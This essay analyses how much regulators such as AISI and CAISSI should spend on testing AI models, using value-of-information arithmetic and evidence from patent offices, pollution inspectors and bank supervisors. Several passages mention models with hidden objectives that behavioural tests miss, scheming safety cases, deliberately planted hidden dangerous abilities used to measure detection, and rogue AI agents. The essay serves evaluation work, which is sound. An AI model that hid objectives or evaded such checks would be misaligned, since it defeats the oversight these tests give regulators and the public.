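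Without a test, releasing every model loses an average of 100 per model and blocking every model loses 45, so the regulator blocks them all. Perfect information would reduce that loss to zero, so spending more than 45 per model on information could not be worthwhile.

With the test, the regulator blocks flagged models and releases the rest. Unsafe models that slip through cost 100(1 − s) on average, and false alarms cost 90% × 10% × 50, which is 4.5. The test is therefore worth

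45 − 4.5 − 100(1 − s) = 40.5 − 100(1 − s).

| Detection rate | Worth of the test | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 20.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.5 | 10 | 20.5 |
| 0.95 | 35.5 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 0.99 | 39.5 | 100 | −60.5 |

The best detection rate is 0.9, because raising the rate from 0.89 to 0.90 costs about 0.9 and raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 costs about 1.1, while each increase prevents an expected loss of 1. A regulator that stops at 0.8 spends too little, and one that continues to 0.95 spends too much. Both have a net gain of 15.5, so an auditor who checked only whether the benefits of testing exceeded its cost would approve of both.

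### Why a little testing can be worth nothing

The formula gives zero at s = 0.595, and any weaker test is also worthless, because this regulator releases a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 4.8%. A clean result from a test with a detection rate of 0.5 lowers that chance from 10% to 5.8%, so the regulator still blocks the model and has spent 2 without changing its decision.

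The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1984. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates their result, which is that the first small amount of information has zero marginal value under fairly ordinary conditions. If more information is worth anything, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range. Buyers will therefore avoid small quantities, and producers of information will tend to specialise. A regulator with 20 to spend on ten models could test all ten at a detection rate of 0.5 and gain nothing. If it spent the same money testing only two of them at a rate of 0.9, the tests would be worth 61.

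Chade and Schlee point out that the theorem can fail when two options look equally good before any testing. For example, if releasing an unsafe model caused a loss of 450, blocking everything and releasing everything would both lose 45, so any test that flagged unsafe models more often than safe ones would have some value. The theorem also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer's *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that if the buyer always gets the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount has positive value.

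For example, suppose a quick check can prove that one in twenty safe models is safe, perhaps because it performs poorly at every task, but reveals nothing about the rest. Releasing the models it clears saves 2.25 per model tested. A new evaluation body with little money might do well to look for cheap checks that settle a few cases, instead of running weak tests on every model.

A test can also be too small for the claim it is meant to support. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that developers can calculate the necessary size before they start. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get harmful answers and gets none, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts. So 300 attempts are enough for a regulator whose limit is 1%, but not for one whose limit is one in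 10,000.

### What the regulator can do with the result

If the law lets the regulator block a model only when it has evidence of danger, then without a test the regulator must allow every release and lose 100. The test with a detection rate of 0.9 still reduces the loss to 14.5, so the test is now worth 85.5 instead of 30.5.

The extra 55 comes from the law, because a flag now allows the regulator to do what it would have preferred to do anyway. Even a useless test that flagged one model in ten at random would be worth 5.5 to this regulator. The best detection rate is still 0.9, since each further improvement in detection prevents as much harm as before. But a small testing budget can now be well worth having, though it would be worthless to a regulator that blocks by default.

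If the regulator can never block a model, even a perfect test has no value for the decision to block, but it may have value in other ways. AISI can't block models, for example, but developers can fix the dangers it finds. If they fixed half of the real dangers found by a team with a detection rate of 0.9, the team would save 45 per model.

A regulator may also have a middle option, such as allowing a model's release only to vetted users. Suppose the loss from this option is 10 if the model is safe and 110 if it isn't. Restricting every model without testing then leads to an average loss of 20, and the test with a detection rate of 0.9 is worth only 6.3, less than it costs.

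Stephenson describes the same effect on officials. Their incentive to do research depends on how much better they expect the outcome to be with it than without it, so an acceptable compromise gives them less reason to investigate. A regulator that must either ban a hazardous product or leave it alone will study the hazard more closely than one that can issue licences. But removing the compromise can still lead to a worse outcome. In the example, restricting every model, which is the middle option, loses 20, while testing without that option loses 24.5, including the cost of the test. Fenwick and colleagues discuss a similar option in health care, where a payer covers a new treatment only for patients in a study until the evidence improves.

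The effect of paperwork requirements also depends on what officials would do without research. In *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007), Stephenson finds that making a new regulation more burdensome to adopt leads an agency to learn more if it would otherwise have regulated in ignorance, and less if it would otherwise have done nothing. So requiring extensive evidence for every decision to block an AI model might lead a cautious regulator to investigate more and discourage a permissive one from investigating at all. His *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law* (2008) adds that a court can make an agency do more research by forbidding action without supporting evidence, but the standard that produces the most research may not produce the best decisions.

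### When nobody knows how bad the harm would be

The cost of releasing an unsafe model, set at 1,000, is the least certain number in the example. Here is what changes if it is 250 or 4,000 instead.

| Cost of releasing an unsafe model | Without a test | Best detection rate | Cost of that test | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Release all, lose 25 | 0.8 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | Block all, lose 45 | 0.9 | 10 | 20.5 |
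| 4,000 | Block all, lose 45 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.5 |

When the harm is below about 112, the regulator should release everything untested. At 4,000, it needs a better test, but testing is barely better than blocking everything. Above about 4,100, it should block everything unless testing becomes cheaper or more accurate. So greater danger justifies spending more on tests only up to a point, beyond which a regulator with the power to block does better to block.

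Under this cost formula, the best budget rises with the square root of the harm, so a sixteenfold difference in harm changes the budget only fourfold. Real costs may follow a different curve, though, and the decision whether to test at all is more sensitive to the harm.

Research into the size of the harm can also be valuable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the harm is 250 and a 20% chance that it is 4,000, so the average is still 1,000. A regulator without tests would lose 45 on average, or 29 if it learned which figure was right, so the knowledge is worth 16. If the regulator can also buy the best test for each case, the same knowledge is worth only 4, so testing and research into the harm are substitutes here.

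These calculations assume that someone can estimate the probability of the harm. For a biological catastrophe caused with an AI model's help, there is no track record on which to base an estimate. Stephenson considers this objection, which goes back to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks with known odds and uncertainties without them. He answers that officials need only act as if they had probabilities in mind, and that people who dislike unknown odds should, other things being equal, do more research than the standard theory predicts.

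The example suggests that other things often aren't equal. Officials who plan for the worst plausible case, and put its harm above 4,100, will block every model and have no use for the test. Blocking everything looks safe only because the example fixes the harm of holding back a safe model at 50. That figure is also a guess, since it has to include harms such as security flaws left open that defenders would have fixed with the model's help. A regulator would do better to publish its calculation using a range of values for both harms than to defend a single estimate.

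A regulator may also be unable to reach a high enough detection rate, no matter how much it spends. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests, however well done, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives, and that methods for examining its inner workings are too immature to fill the gap alone. A regulator facing a harm of 4,000 needs a detection rate of about 90% before a clean result changes its decision. If the best available test caught only 85% of models with hidden objectives, it would be no use to that regulator, and spending more on the same kind of test would be over-investment, even with enormous stakes.

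### What a regulator can observe

Real regulators don't know their detection rate or the true cost of improving it. They have to rely on indirect signs.

The most direct sign is how often an evaluation changes a decision. Before a test, a regulator can write down what it would do without the result, then compare that with what it does afterwards. In the example, the test with a detection rate of 0.9 leads the regulator to release 82 models in 100 that it would otherwise have blocked. If evaluations never change decisions, they may be too weak, or the people deciding may ignore them. The latter seems to have happened with the US testing centre's results before the export-control order on Anthropic's models. It may also be that the prospect of a check keeps developers honest. The regulator would have to find out which explanation is right before cutting or raising the budget.

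Problems that evaluators miss and others find later are a sign that the regulator is spending too little on expertise, but serious ones should be rare. If one model in ten is unsafe and evaluators catch 90% of unsafe models, they will pass one unsafe model for every 100 they check. At 20 releases a year, that is one miss every five years on average. Smaller failures, such as new ways around a model's safeguards, turn up more often and give quicker feedback.

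A regulator can speed this up by planting faults. It could train some models to have a hidden dangerous ability, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many its evaluators catch. Evaluators with a true detection rate of 0.9 would catch all of 30 planted faults only about 4% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that their true rate is higher. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.8 from 0.9 would take about 100 planted faults. The results will overstate the detection rate if planted faults are easier to find than natural ones.

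A regulator can also estimate its evaluators' detection rate without planting problems, by having another team repeat the tests. Suppose the regulator's evaluators find 12 problems in a model and an outside team finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The evaluators caught 8 of the outside team's 10, which suggests a detection rate of about 0.8. The model then probably has about 15 problems (12 ÷ 0.8), one of which neither team has found. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all problems are equally hard to find. If both teams use the same methods, they will overlook the same problems and the estimated detection rate will be too high.

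The other team also needs good access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), on an outside review of a safety argument from Google's AI laboratory, concludes that such a review is only as useful as the information, structure and access the developer provides. Outsiders with poor access will find mostly the easy problems, which the regulator's staff will also have found, so the regulator will look better at finding problems than it is. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that results for AI agents are incomplete without a measure of how far different graders agree. When graders disagree as widely as the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, more graders may be a better investment than more tests.

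A backlog of models waiting for evaluation may mean that the regulator has too few staff, or that it runs long tests on models that don't need them. One way to tell is to check how often the last week of an evaluation changed its conclusion. If it rarely did, shorter tests would clear the backlog without new hires.

### Why headcounts and spending ratios mislead

In the example, the same team at the same cost was worth 30.5, 85.5 or nothing, depending only on what the regulator could do with its findings. A staffing target for the AI Office therefore means little unless we know which decisions the staff will inform. The same problem affects comparisons of one agency's headcount with another's, or of a government's testing budget with what developers spend. People make these comparisons because counting staff is much easier than estimating a detection rate. Studies of patent offices, safety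 inspectorates and bank supervisors are more useful, because they measure what extra staff or time achieved.

Disclosure also makes a regulator's budget an unreliable measure of its skill. Suppose developers share enough about their methods to cut the cost of achieving any given detection rate by three quarters. The regulator's best budget falls from 10 to 5, and its best detection rate rises from 0.9 to 0.95. A comparison of budgets would suggest that the regulator had fallen behind, even though it had become better at finding dangerous models.

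The return on each dollar is also a misleading guide. In introductory slides on the method, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) calculates both a test's net benefit and its return on investment, which is the net benefit divided by the cost. In the example, the return falls from 3.1 at a detection rate of 0.8 to about 2 at 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.95. A treasury that chose the highest return would stop at a detection rate of about 0.8 and give up a net gain of 5 per model.

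A regulator can also spend the right amount in total but too much on one kind of test and too little on another. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Doubling the spending on the usual kinds of questions would not fill that gap.

### Why agencies spend too little

Stephenson thinks that public agencies usually do too little research, because most of the benefit of a better decision goes to the public while most of the burden, in effort and lost leisure, falls on the official. In an example he takes from the economist Gordon Tullock, a judge can settle a difficult case quickly or think hard to get it right. The judge has to do the thinking, but almost all of the benefit goes to others. This applies even to dedicated officials, because society gains much more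 from a good decision than they gain in personal satisfaction. A bigger budget helps only partly, because the agency will divert some of it to work that it values more than society does.

Benefits that spill over to other countries cause the same problem between governments. If AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, users everywhere are safer, but British taxpayers paid for the work. Suppose only a quarter of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on the country that tests it. A government that counted only that share would plan as if the harm were 250 and spend 5 instead of 10, which buys a detection rate of 0.8. Each government may also hope that another will do the testing, and the model would then get even less scrutiny.

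Politicians have reasons of their own to spend too little. An evaluation team takes years to build, so the minister who funds it may have left office before it is useful. Few voters will thank anyone for a disaster that the team prevented. Stephenson notes that outsiders often can't observe how much research an agency did, or judge the quality of a decision whose consequences take years to appear. That makes it hard to reward officials for doing the research or punish them for skipping it.

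### Why agencies spend too much

Regulators sometimes spend too much on information, too. Stephenson mentions agencies that have too large a stake in one project, or that neglect work that matters more to society than to them in order to do research. More information can even make decisions worse if it makes officials overconfident in a false belief.

When several public bodies test the same models, they risk duplicating each other's work. Suppose that, in the original example, a second team with a detection rate of 0.9 re-tests every model that passed. If it uses the same methods as the first team, it may catch nothing new and waste 8.2 per model. If its errors are independent of the first team's, it prevents losses of 9 but adds 4.05 in false alarms, and it still isn't worth its cost. When the harm is 4,000, however, two independent teams give a net gain of 14.25 over blocking every model,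 compared with 0.5 for one very good team. A second team is therefore worth paying for when the potential harm is large and the teams work differently.

A regulator also wastes money by testing models that are very likely to be harmless. If only one model in 100 were unsafe, the test with a detection rate of 0.9 would cost 10 and be worth about 4, so the regulator should release every model untested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* likewise says that not every AI tool needs independent verification, and that the need depends on where and how people use the tool.

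Delay can cost more than the test itself. If the test with a detection rate of 0.9 takes so long that each safe model loses a fifth of its value of 50, the net gain falls from 20.5 to 12.4. Chemical regulators have studied this trade-off in detail. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) divides the cost of a test by the number of years in which it supports a correct decision, giving less weight to later years. In its illustration, a $5 million test that takes ten years and leads to the right decision 90% of the time costs $0.85 million per year of correct decisions over 20 years. By the same arithmetic, making the test infallible would lower that to $0.76 million, while finishing it in two years would lower it to $0.42 million.

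EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compared a five-day animal study of gene activity with the traditional two-year rodent study. The five-day study, which EPA developed, presumably gives a less certain answer, but EPA preferred it in most of the scenarios it considered because regulators could act sooner. This supports using fast, cheap tests for AI models, which go out of date quickly. It doesn't settle whether such tests are best for the worst dangers, because Price and colleagues count every wrong decision equally, and releasing a model that helps someone build a weapon is far worse than holding back a safe one.

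## What studies of other regulators show about extra staff, time and skill

AI regulators are probably too new for anyone to have measured what an extra evaluator or an extra week of testing achieves. Economists and legal scholars have measured what extra staff or time achieves for patent examiners, pollution inspectors and bank supervisors, who also check on people who know more than they do.

### Whether patent examiners should take twice as long

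A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention, and an invention qualifies only if it is new and not obvious. Applicants to the US Patent Office must disclose the relevant earlier work they know about, but they don't have to look for any. Around 2000, an examiner had about 18 hours to read an application, search for earlier inventions, write objections and deal with the applicant's replies. When courts ruled on whether a patent was valid, they struck it down 46% of the time.

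Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, defended this haste. He estimated that at most 2% of patents lead to a lawsuit, and that owners sue over or collect royalties on only about 5%. Owners use the others to impress investors, leave them unused or let them lapse by not paying the fees, and it hardly matters whether those patents are valid. Lemley therefore thought it cheaper to let bad patents through and leave courts to examine the few that somebody tries to enforce. He called the office "rationally ignorant", an economist's term for someone who doesn't learn a fact because learning it costs more than it is worth. He pointed out that nobody would want examiners to spend 1,000 hours on every application, so people disagree only about how much ignorance to accept.

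Lemley's calculation starts from about 275,000 applications a year. He assumed that doubling the examination to 36 hours would raise the cost of a new application from $20,000 to $30,000, because fees would go up and lawyers would have more objections to answer. Even if a tenth of applicants gave up, the total cost would rise by $1.52 billion a year. Companies spent about $2.62 billion a year on patent lawsuits and licences. If longer examinations eliminated 10% of patents, and the same share of lawsuits and licences, they would save $262 million, about a sixth of the added cost. Under the far more generous assumption that examiners would catch every patent that courts now strike down, the saving rose to $1.21 billion, still less than the added cost.

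The 10% was a guess. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) measured the effect of review time in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* Each time the Patent Office promotes examiners to a higher pay grade, it cuts their time per application by 10 to 15%. An examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7 for the same application. Supervisors assign applications within a technology group more or less at random, so Frakes and Wasserman could track how the same examiners' decisions changed as they were promoted. They used 1.4 million applications that reached a final decision by July 2012.

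As examiners' time halved, they searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take especially long to write. The share of applications they granted also rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Their mistakes were to grant too many patents because the law presumes that an application is good, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse one has to grant it.

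Owners were less likely to renew the extra patents, and other inventors were less likely to cite them, which suggests that granting them was a mistake and not that examiners with more time were too strict. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) also looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had applied in Europe and Japan too. The foreign offices were about 7 percentage points less likely to accept an invention approved by a GS-14 examiner in the US than one approved by a GS-7 examiner. The extra patents also led to more lawsuits, as this table shows. The hours are for inventions in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the lawsuits are for all fields.

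| Examiner's grade | Hours per application | Share of GS-7 time | Lawsuits per application, relative to GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 100% | 1 |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 88% | 1.26 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 78% | 1.29 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 70% | 1.36 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 61% | 1.59 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 52% | 1.78 |

As examiners near the top grades, they also gain the right to sign off on their own decisions, which could make them more lenient however much time they have. That can't explain the rise in lawsuits at GS-9, where a senior colleague still reviews every decision. The estimates for individual promotions are too imprecise to show whether extra time has diminishing returns, but there is no sign that GS-7 examiners had more time than they could use.

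### The dispute over the cost

Frakes and Wasserman used these results to redo Lemley's calculation. Doubling examiners' hours would add 7.7 million hours of work a year, at a cost of $660 million in salaries and overheads. It would also lead to 2,436 fewer patent assertions in lawsuits each year, saving about $235,000 each. Those savings total $572 million, or $491 million after discounting at 3% a year because the lawsuits lie in the future. Fewer challenges before the Patent Office's appeal board would save another $112 million.

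| | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in lawsuits | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Yearly cost of doubling review time | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Saving on later disputes | $262 million | $603 million |
| Saving on applicants' legal fees | None (fees rise, and the cost above includes this) | $301 million |
| Net result | Loss of $1.26 billion | Gain of $244 million |

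Even with the larger effect on lawsuits, 44% instead of 10%, Lemley's calculation gives a saving of about $1.15 billion, less than his cost of $1.52 billion. The two sides differ mainly over how much applicants would pay their lawyers. Lemley thought a more thorough examiner would raise more objections and so create more work. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with more time needed about half a round less correspondence per application, presumably because a careful first objection makes a second one unnecessary. Without the $301 million this would save, the benefits they estimate would fall $57 million short of the cost.

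A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, noticed this gap and asked whether more time does lead to fewer rounds. The reviewer also asked whether the office could hire enough examiners as good as the ones it has, and whether $660 million is too low an estimate for an office that already spends nearly $3 billion a year on patents. In their *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman tried a higher estimate of overheads, which would raise the cost to about $810 million. The total benefit is $904 million at a discount rate of 3% and $803 million at 7%, so even with the higher cost and the 7% rate, the reform would still roughly break even.

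The $572 million estimate could also be as low as $332 million or as high as $882 million, depending on the cost of a typical lawsuit. GS-14 examiners do 59% of the reviews, and doubling their time would give them about as much as GS-7 examiners already get. For the lower grades, doubling goes beyond any allowance in the data, so the estimate for them is an extrapolation.

Neither calculation includes the harm a bad patent does to people who never go to court, such as customers who pay higher prices or companies that stay out of a market. Frakes and Wasserman argue that including this harm would strengthen their case. Lemley's plan also depends on somebody challenging the bad patents that matter. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, who argued that challengers often have much weaker incentives than patent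 owners. A company that overturns a patent has to pay its own lawyers, but it frees all its competitors from the patent too.

Frakes and Wasserman seem to have the stronger argument, because they measured what Lemley had to guess, but it is only slightly stronger if we count only legal and staff costs.

### Where extra time helps

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, compared two kinds of drug patent, one harder to check than the other. A patent on an active ingredient describes a chemical structure, so examiners can fairly easily search for earlier versions. A secondary patent covers a feature such as the dosage or the way a patient takes the drug, and it is harder to judge whether that feature was obvious.

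After a promotion cut examiners' time, the share of their secondary patents that the European Patent Office also accepted fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no such effect for patents on active ingredients. The fall was smaller when the European office had acted first and the American examiner might have been able to read its search report. In February 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two extra hours per application, whatever their grade. Agreement with the European office then rose for secondary patents but not for those on active ingredients. This makes it much less likely that something else about promotions explains the results.

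In this case, the European search report substitutes for the American examiner's time. AI evaluation bodies could probably save each other time in the same way by sharing their working notes. The difference between the two kinds of patent also suggests that an AI regulator should put extra hours into questions such as whether a model gives an expert team new help with a weapon, where another week of work could change the answer. Another week on a mathematics benchmark may add little, because a computer can mark it.

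Giving examiners 50% more time for all 23,418 secondary drug applications in a year would cost about $20 million and save $32.2 million in lawsuits. The 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so the saving could be well below the cost. Cheaper generic drugs would also reach the market sooner, by a combined total of 16.9 years across the affected drugs, and patients would gain far more than $20 million from existing drugs. But companies that expect shorter monopolies may develop fewer new drugs, and Frakes and Wasserman leave open whether the reform would be worthwhile overall. A similar calculation for AI would be difficult for a similar reason, since the cost of testing is much easier to estimate than the value of models that developers decide not to build.

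### Experience and knowledge of the field

Experience is harder to study than time, because experienced people also tend to have different jobs. In 2012 Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that patent examiners with more years of service granted more patents, which could mean that examiners become less strict with experience. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners instead. In some of their analyses, examiners granted fewer patents with each year of experience, then more again as soon as a promotion cut their time. In other analyses, grant rates rose at first and fell later. A lower grant rate doesn't prove better judgement, but examiners may have been improving while the office kept cancelling out the improvement by giving them less time.

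An AI evaluation body could easily make the same mistake. If it promotes its best testers and then gives them twice as many models to test, it may conclude that experience does little to improve testing.

Extra time is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know the field. Although Lemley defended quick examinations, he thought the Patent Office had "clearly missed the ball" on software for over a decade. It had failed to hire examiners with software skills and had catalogued earlier software badly, so examiners would have struggled to search it. The office did better after a legal change in 1998 allowed patents on business methods. It wrote new guidelines and began training examiners the next year. This is one lawyer's judgement and he didn't measure the effect, but it fits the earlier point about a minimum useful skill. Doubling examiners' hours would probably have achieved very little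 if they couldn't search earlier software.

### Twice as many inspections in India

Regulators can also use extra staff to check more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random.

Under the programme, the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants as the others, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and the plants complied only slightly better than before.

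This seems to be because the regulator already knew roughly which plants to inspect. When it chooses for itself, it inspects half of the plants less than once a year, but may visit those it expects to pollute most ten times. Penalties fall largely on extreme polluters, and a random visit is more likely to find a moderate offender, who gets a citation and perhaps little else. In terms of the earlier condition for deterrence, the experiment doubled the share of plants checked, q, but the penalty, F, was small for most of them.

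Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections reduce pollution three times as much when the regulator chooses where to inspect as when the same number are assigned at random. This estimate depends on the assumptions of the model they fitted to the experiment. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. So officials who know a little about where to look can do much better than random selection, and would do better still if they knew more.

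Random audits looked more attractive in the theory of costly state verification, but in that theory an auditor who catches a lie can penalise the liar. An AI regulator that picks tests at random should therefore ensure that a bad result has consequences, and should leave its specialists some time to follow their suspicions. The Indian programme would have scored very well on the number of tests run or flaws reported, so the regulator should also be careful about treating those counts as signs of success.

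### What happened when bank supervisors left

Cutting staff can also show what they were achieving. In the 1980s, US officials moved a regulatory office from Little Rock to Dallas. The office supervised savings and loan associations, which are banks that mainly make home loans, in several states. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left instead of moving, and most of the remaining 11 were junior administrators. Two field agents had to supervise almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

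The rules stayed the same, so a rule change cannot explain any change in the banks' behaviour. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that the banks made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. The failures also cost more, partly because insolvent banks stayed open longer. In 1986 the authorities brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks. An earlier version of the paper (2017) reports that the additional risk-taking then stopped.

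Manela (2018), discussing the paper at a conference, gave two reasons why such effects are hard to prove. Supervisors may pay more attention to banks that are already risky, which would make supervision look harmful. A bad economy could also increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. The move to Dallas avoids the first problem because staff left due to the relocation, not because of anything the banks had done. To address the second, Kandrac and Schlusche looked at similar institutions with a different supervisor and found none of the same patterns.

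This is strong evidence about the effect of losing nearly all supervisors, but much weaker evidence about whether 60 supervisors would have been better than 48. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* addresses that question more directly by comparing top-ranked banks, which receive more supervisory attention, with similar banks that receive less. The first group held safer loans and was hurt less by industry downturns, but grew as fast and was as profitable. This comparison is weaker evidence than a natural experiment because the two groups could differ in ways that nobody measured.

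An AI evaluation body could lose its staff just as suddenly, and would find it harder to recover. The bank regulators could borrow 250 trained people from other districts, but no government has other AI evaluators doing the same job whom it could borrow.

### What carries over to AI

Lemley's case for light checking of patents is that most of them never matter and courts can correct many of the mistakes later. Most AI products, and many minor flaws in the leading models, are similar. If users find a way around a safeguard and it does little harm, the developer can fix it then, which may be cheaper than searching for every such flaw before release. Neither reason applies to a claim like Anthropic's about CB-2, because large numbers of people use each leading model and no court can undo a biological attack.

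The finding that time pressure leads to approvals probably applies to AISI and its US counterpart too. Neither can block a release, so if their testers run out of time, the release goes ahead, much as an application becomes a patent when the examiner finds no reason to refuse it. Rushed testing should therefore lead mainly to missed dangers. A regulator that blocked models until it was satisfied would instead hold back safe models when it was short of time.

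The sizes of these effects don't apply to AI, so the 44% figure can't be used to predict how much difference doubling an AI evaluator's time would make. Patent examiners and bank supervisors also use methods that stay useful for years, whereas AI tests can go out of date within months. Experience may therefore matter less in AI, or it may matter more because someone has to invent the new tests.

It would also be hard to repeat these studies for AI. Suppose evaluators miss a serious problem in one release out of five, and doubling their time would cut that rate by 44%. A trial would need about 530 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 major releases a year, that would take nearly 27 years, assuming that somebody eventually finds every problem the evaluators missed. Patent scholars can use the European Patent Office as a benchmark because it applies nearly the same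 legal standard to the same inventions. AI developers set many of their own thresholds, so two evaluation bodies could disagree about a model only because they judged it against different standards.

Regulators could learn faster by running experiments within each release. Jotwell criticised the Patent Office for not assigning applicants to its pilot schemes at random, which made it hard to tell whether the schemes worked. An AI evaluation body could divide its work on each model into, say, ten areas, give five of them, chosen at random, twice the usual time, and record what the extra time turned up. With 20 releases a year, it would have 530 results in under three years. It would need more than that, because results from the same model are likely to resemble each other, but it would still learn whether extra time helps soon enough to use the answer.

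## How evaluation budgets are set, funded and spent

Without such experiments, politicians have to guess how much testing to pay for. In June 2026, a US House committee considered H.R. 9363, which would authorise $20 million a year for CAISSI. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because he thought nobody could yet know how much the centre needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

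Britain already spends several times as much as the US on testing AI models, but sources disagree about how many times.

### Six times or eight times

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose published yearly plans (DSIT, 2025) give it £66 million for the financial year that ended in March 2026 and £60 million a year for the next four years. Those four years total £240 million, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as part of the department's settlement. An opinion piece in Mint gives the usual figures, £240 million from the government in 2025 and about £66 million a year, which look like a lump sum and a yearly budget.

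AISI's planned annual budget fell by 9% in April 2026, from £66 million to £60 million. In a footnote to its plans, DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain current operations. If inflation is 2% a year, £60 million in the last year of the plans will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26. Meanwhile, tests of the newest models have become much more expensive to run.

The government then changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026, without saying how many years it covers. In the same announcement, HM Treasury specified three years for new funding for another body, the AI Economics Institute. If AISI's money also covers three years, from April 2027 to March 2030, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it covers only two, the budget will rise to £120 million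 a year and then drop back to £60 million.

The table converts yearly amounts to dollars at about $1.34 to the pound, the rate Hürriyet Daily News used in October 2026 in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

| Body | Period | Yearly amount | In dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | April 2025 to March 2026 | £66m | $88m | Allocated |
| AISI | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60m | $80m | Planned in October 2025 |
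| AISI | April 2027 to March 2030 | £100m | $134m | If the extra £120m covers three years |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2026 | $10m | $10m | Appropriated |
| CAISSI | 2026, with half of a two-year loan | $15m | $15m | Available |
| CAISSI | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20m | $20m | Proposed in H.R. 9363 |
| CAISSI | No fixed period | About $100m | About $100m | Obernolte's estimate of the need |
| AI Office | – | – | – | Part of the Commission's wider budget |

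Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times that of the American centre. It counted about $15 million for the centre: the $10 million Congress appropriated, plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. AISI's £66 million is 5.9 times that. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That ratio leaves out the loan and matches AISI's current £60 million.

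The ratio of eight is better for comparing lasting expertise, because a loan spread over two years can't pay for permanent staff. Neither ratio includes the extra £120 million. If that covers three years and Congress does nothing, AISI will have about 13 times as much funding.

The AI Office doesn't fit the comparison. It has no agency budget of its own, and it promotes the use of AI as well as enforcing the law. Even a total for the whole office would be a poor measure of its spending on testing.

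### What the totals hide

DSIT reports AISI's budget as a single line, without separating staff, computing, grants and outside contracts. If Transformer's ratios are right, AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, so it may spend nearly twice as much per person. The difference could go to better pay, which helps AISI keep expertise, or to grants, which build expertise elsewhere.

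Congress gave the American centre $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If the centre had spent all $30 million on the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May, they would have cost less than $750,000 each on average. The true average must be lower, since the centre also has to manage agreements with developers and coordinate other agencies.

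CAISSI has an eighth of AISI's budget, but it can't scale down every activity in proportion. Running the $1.9 million laboratory trial with beginners every six months would take less than 5% of AISI's yearly budget but 38% of CAISSI's, so CAISSI would probably have to give up trials of this kind.

Britain also funds AI security outside AISI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the October Budget, of which £120 million is for AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit could give AISI real failures to test for, or compete with it for the same few specialists.

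### Money from the legislature

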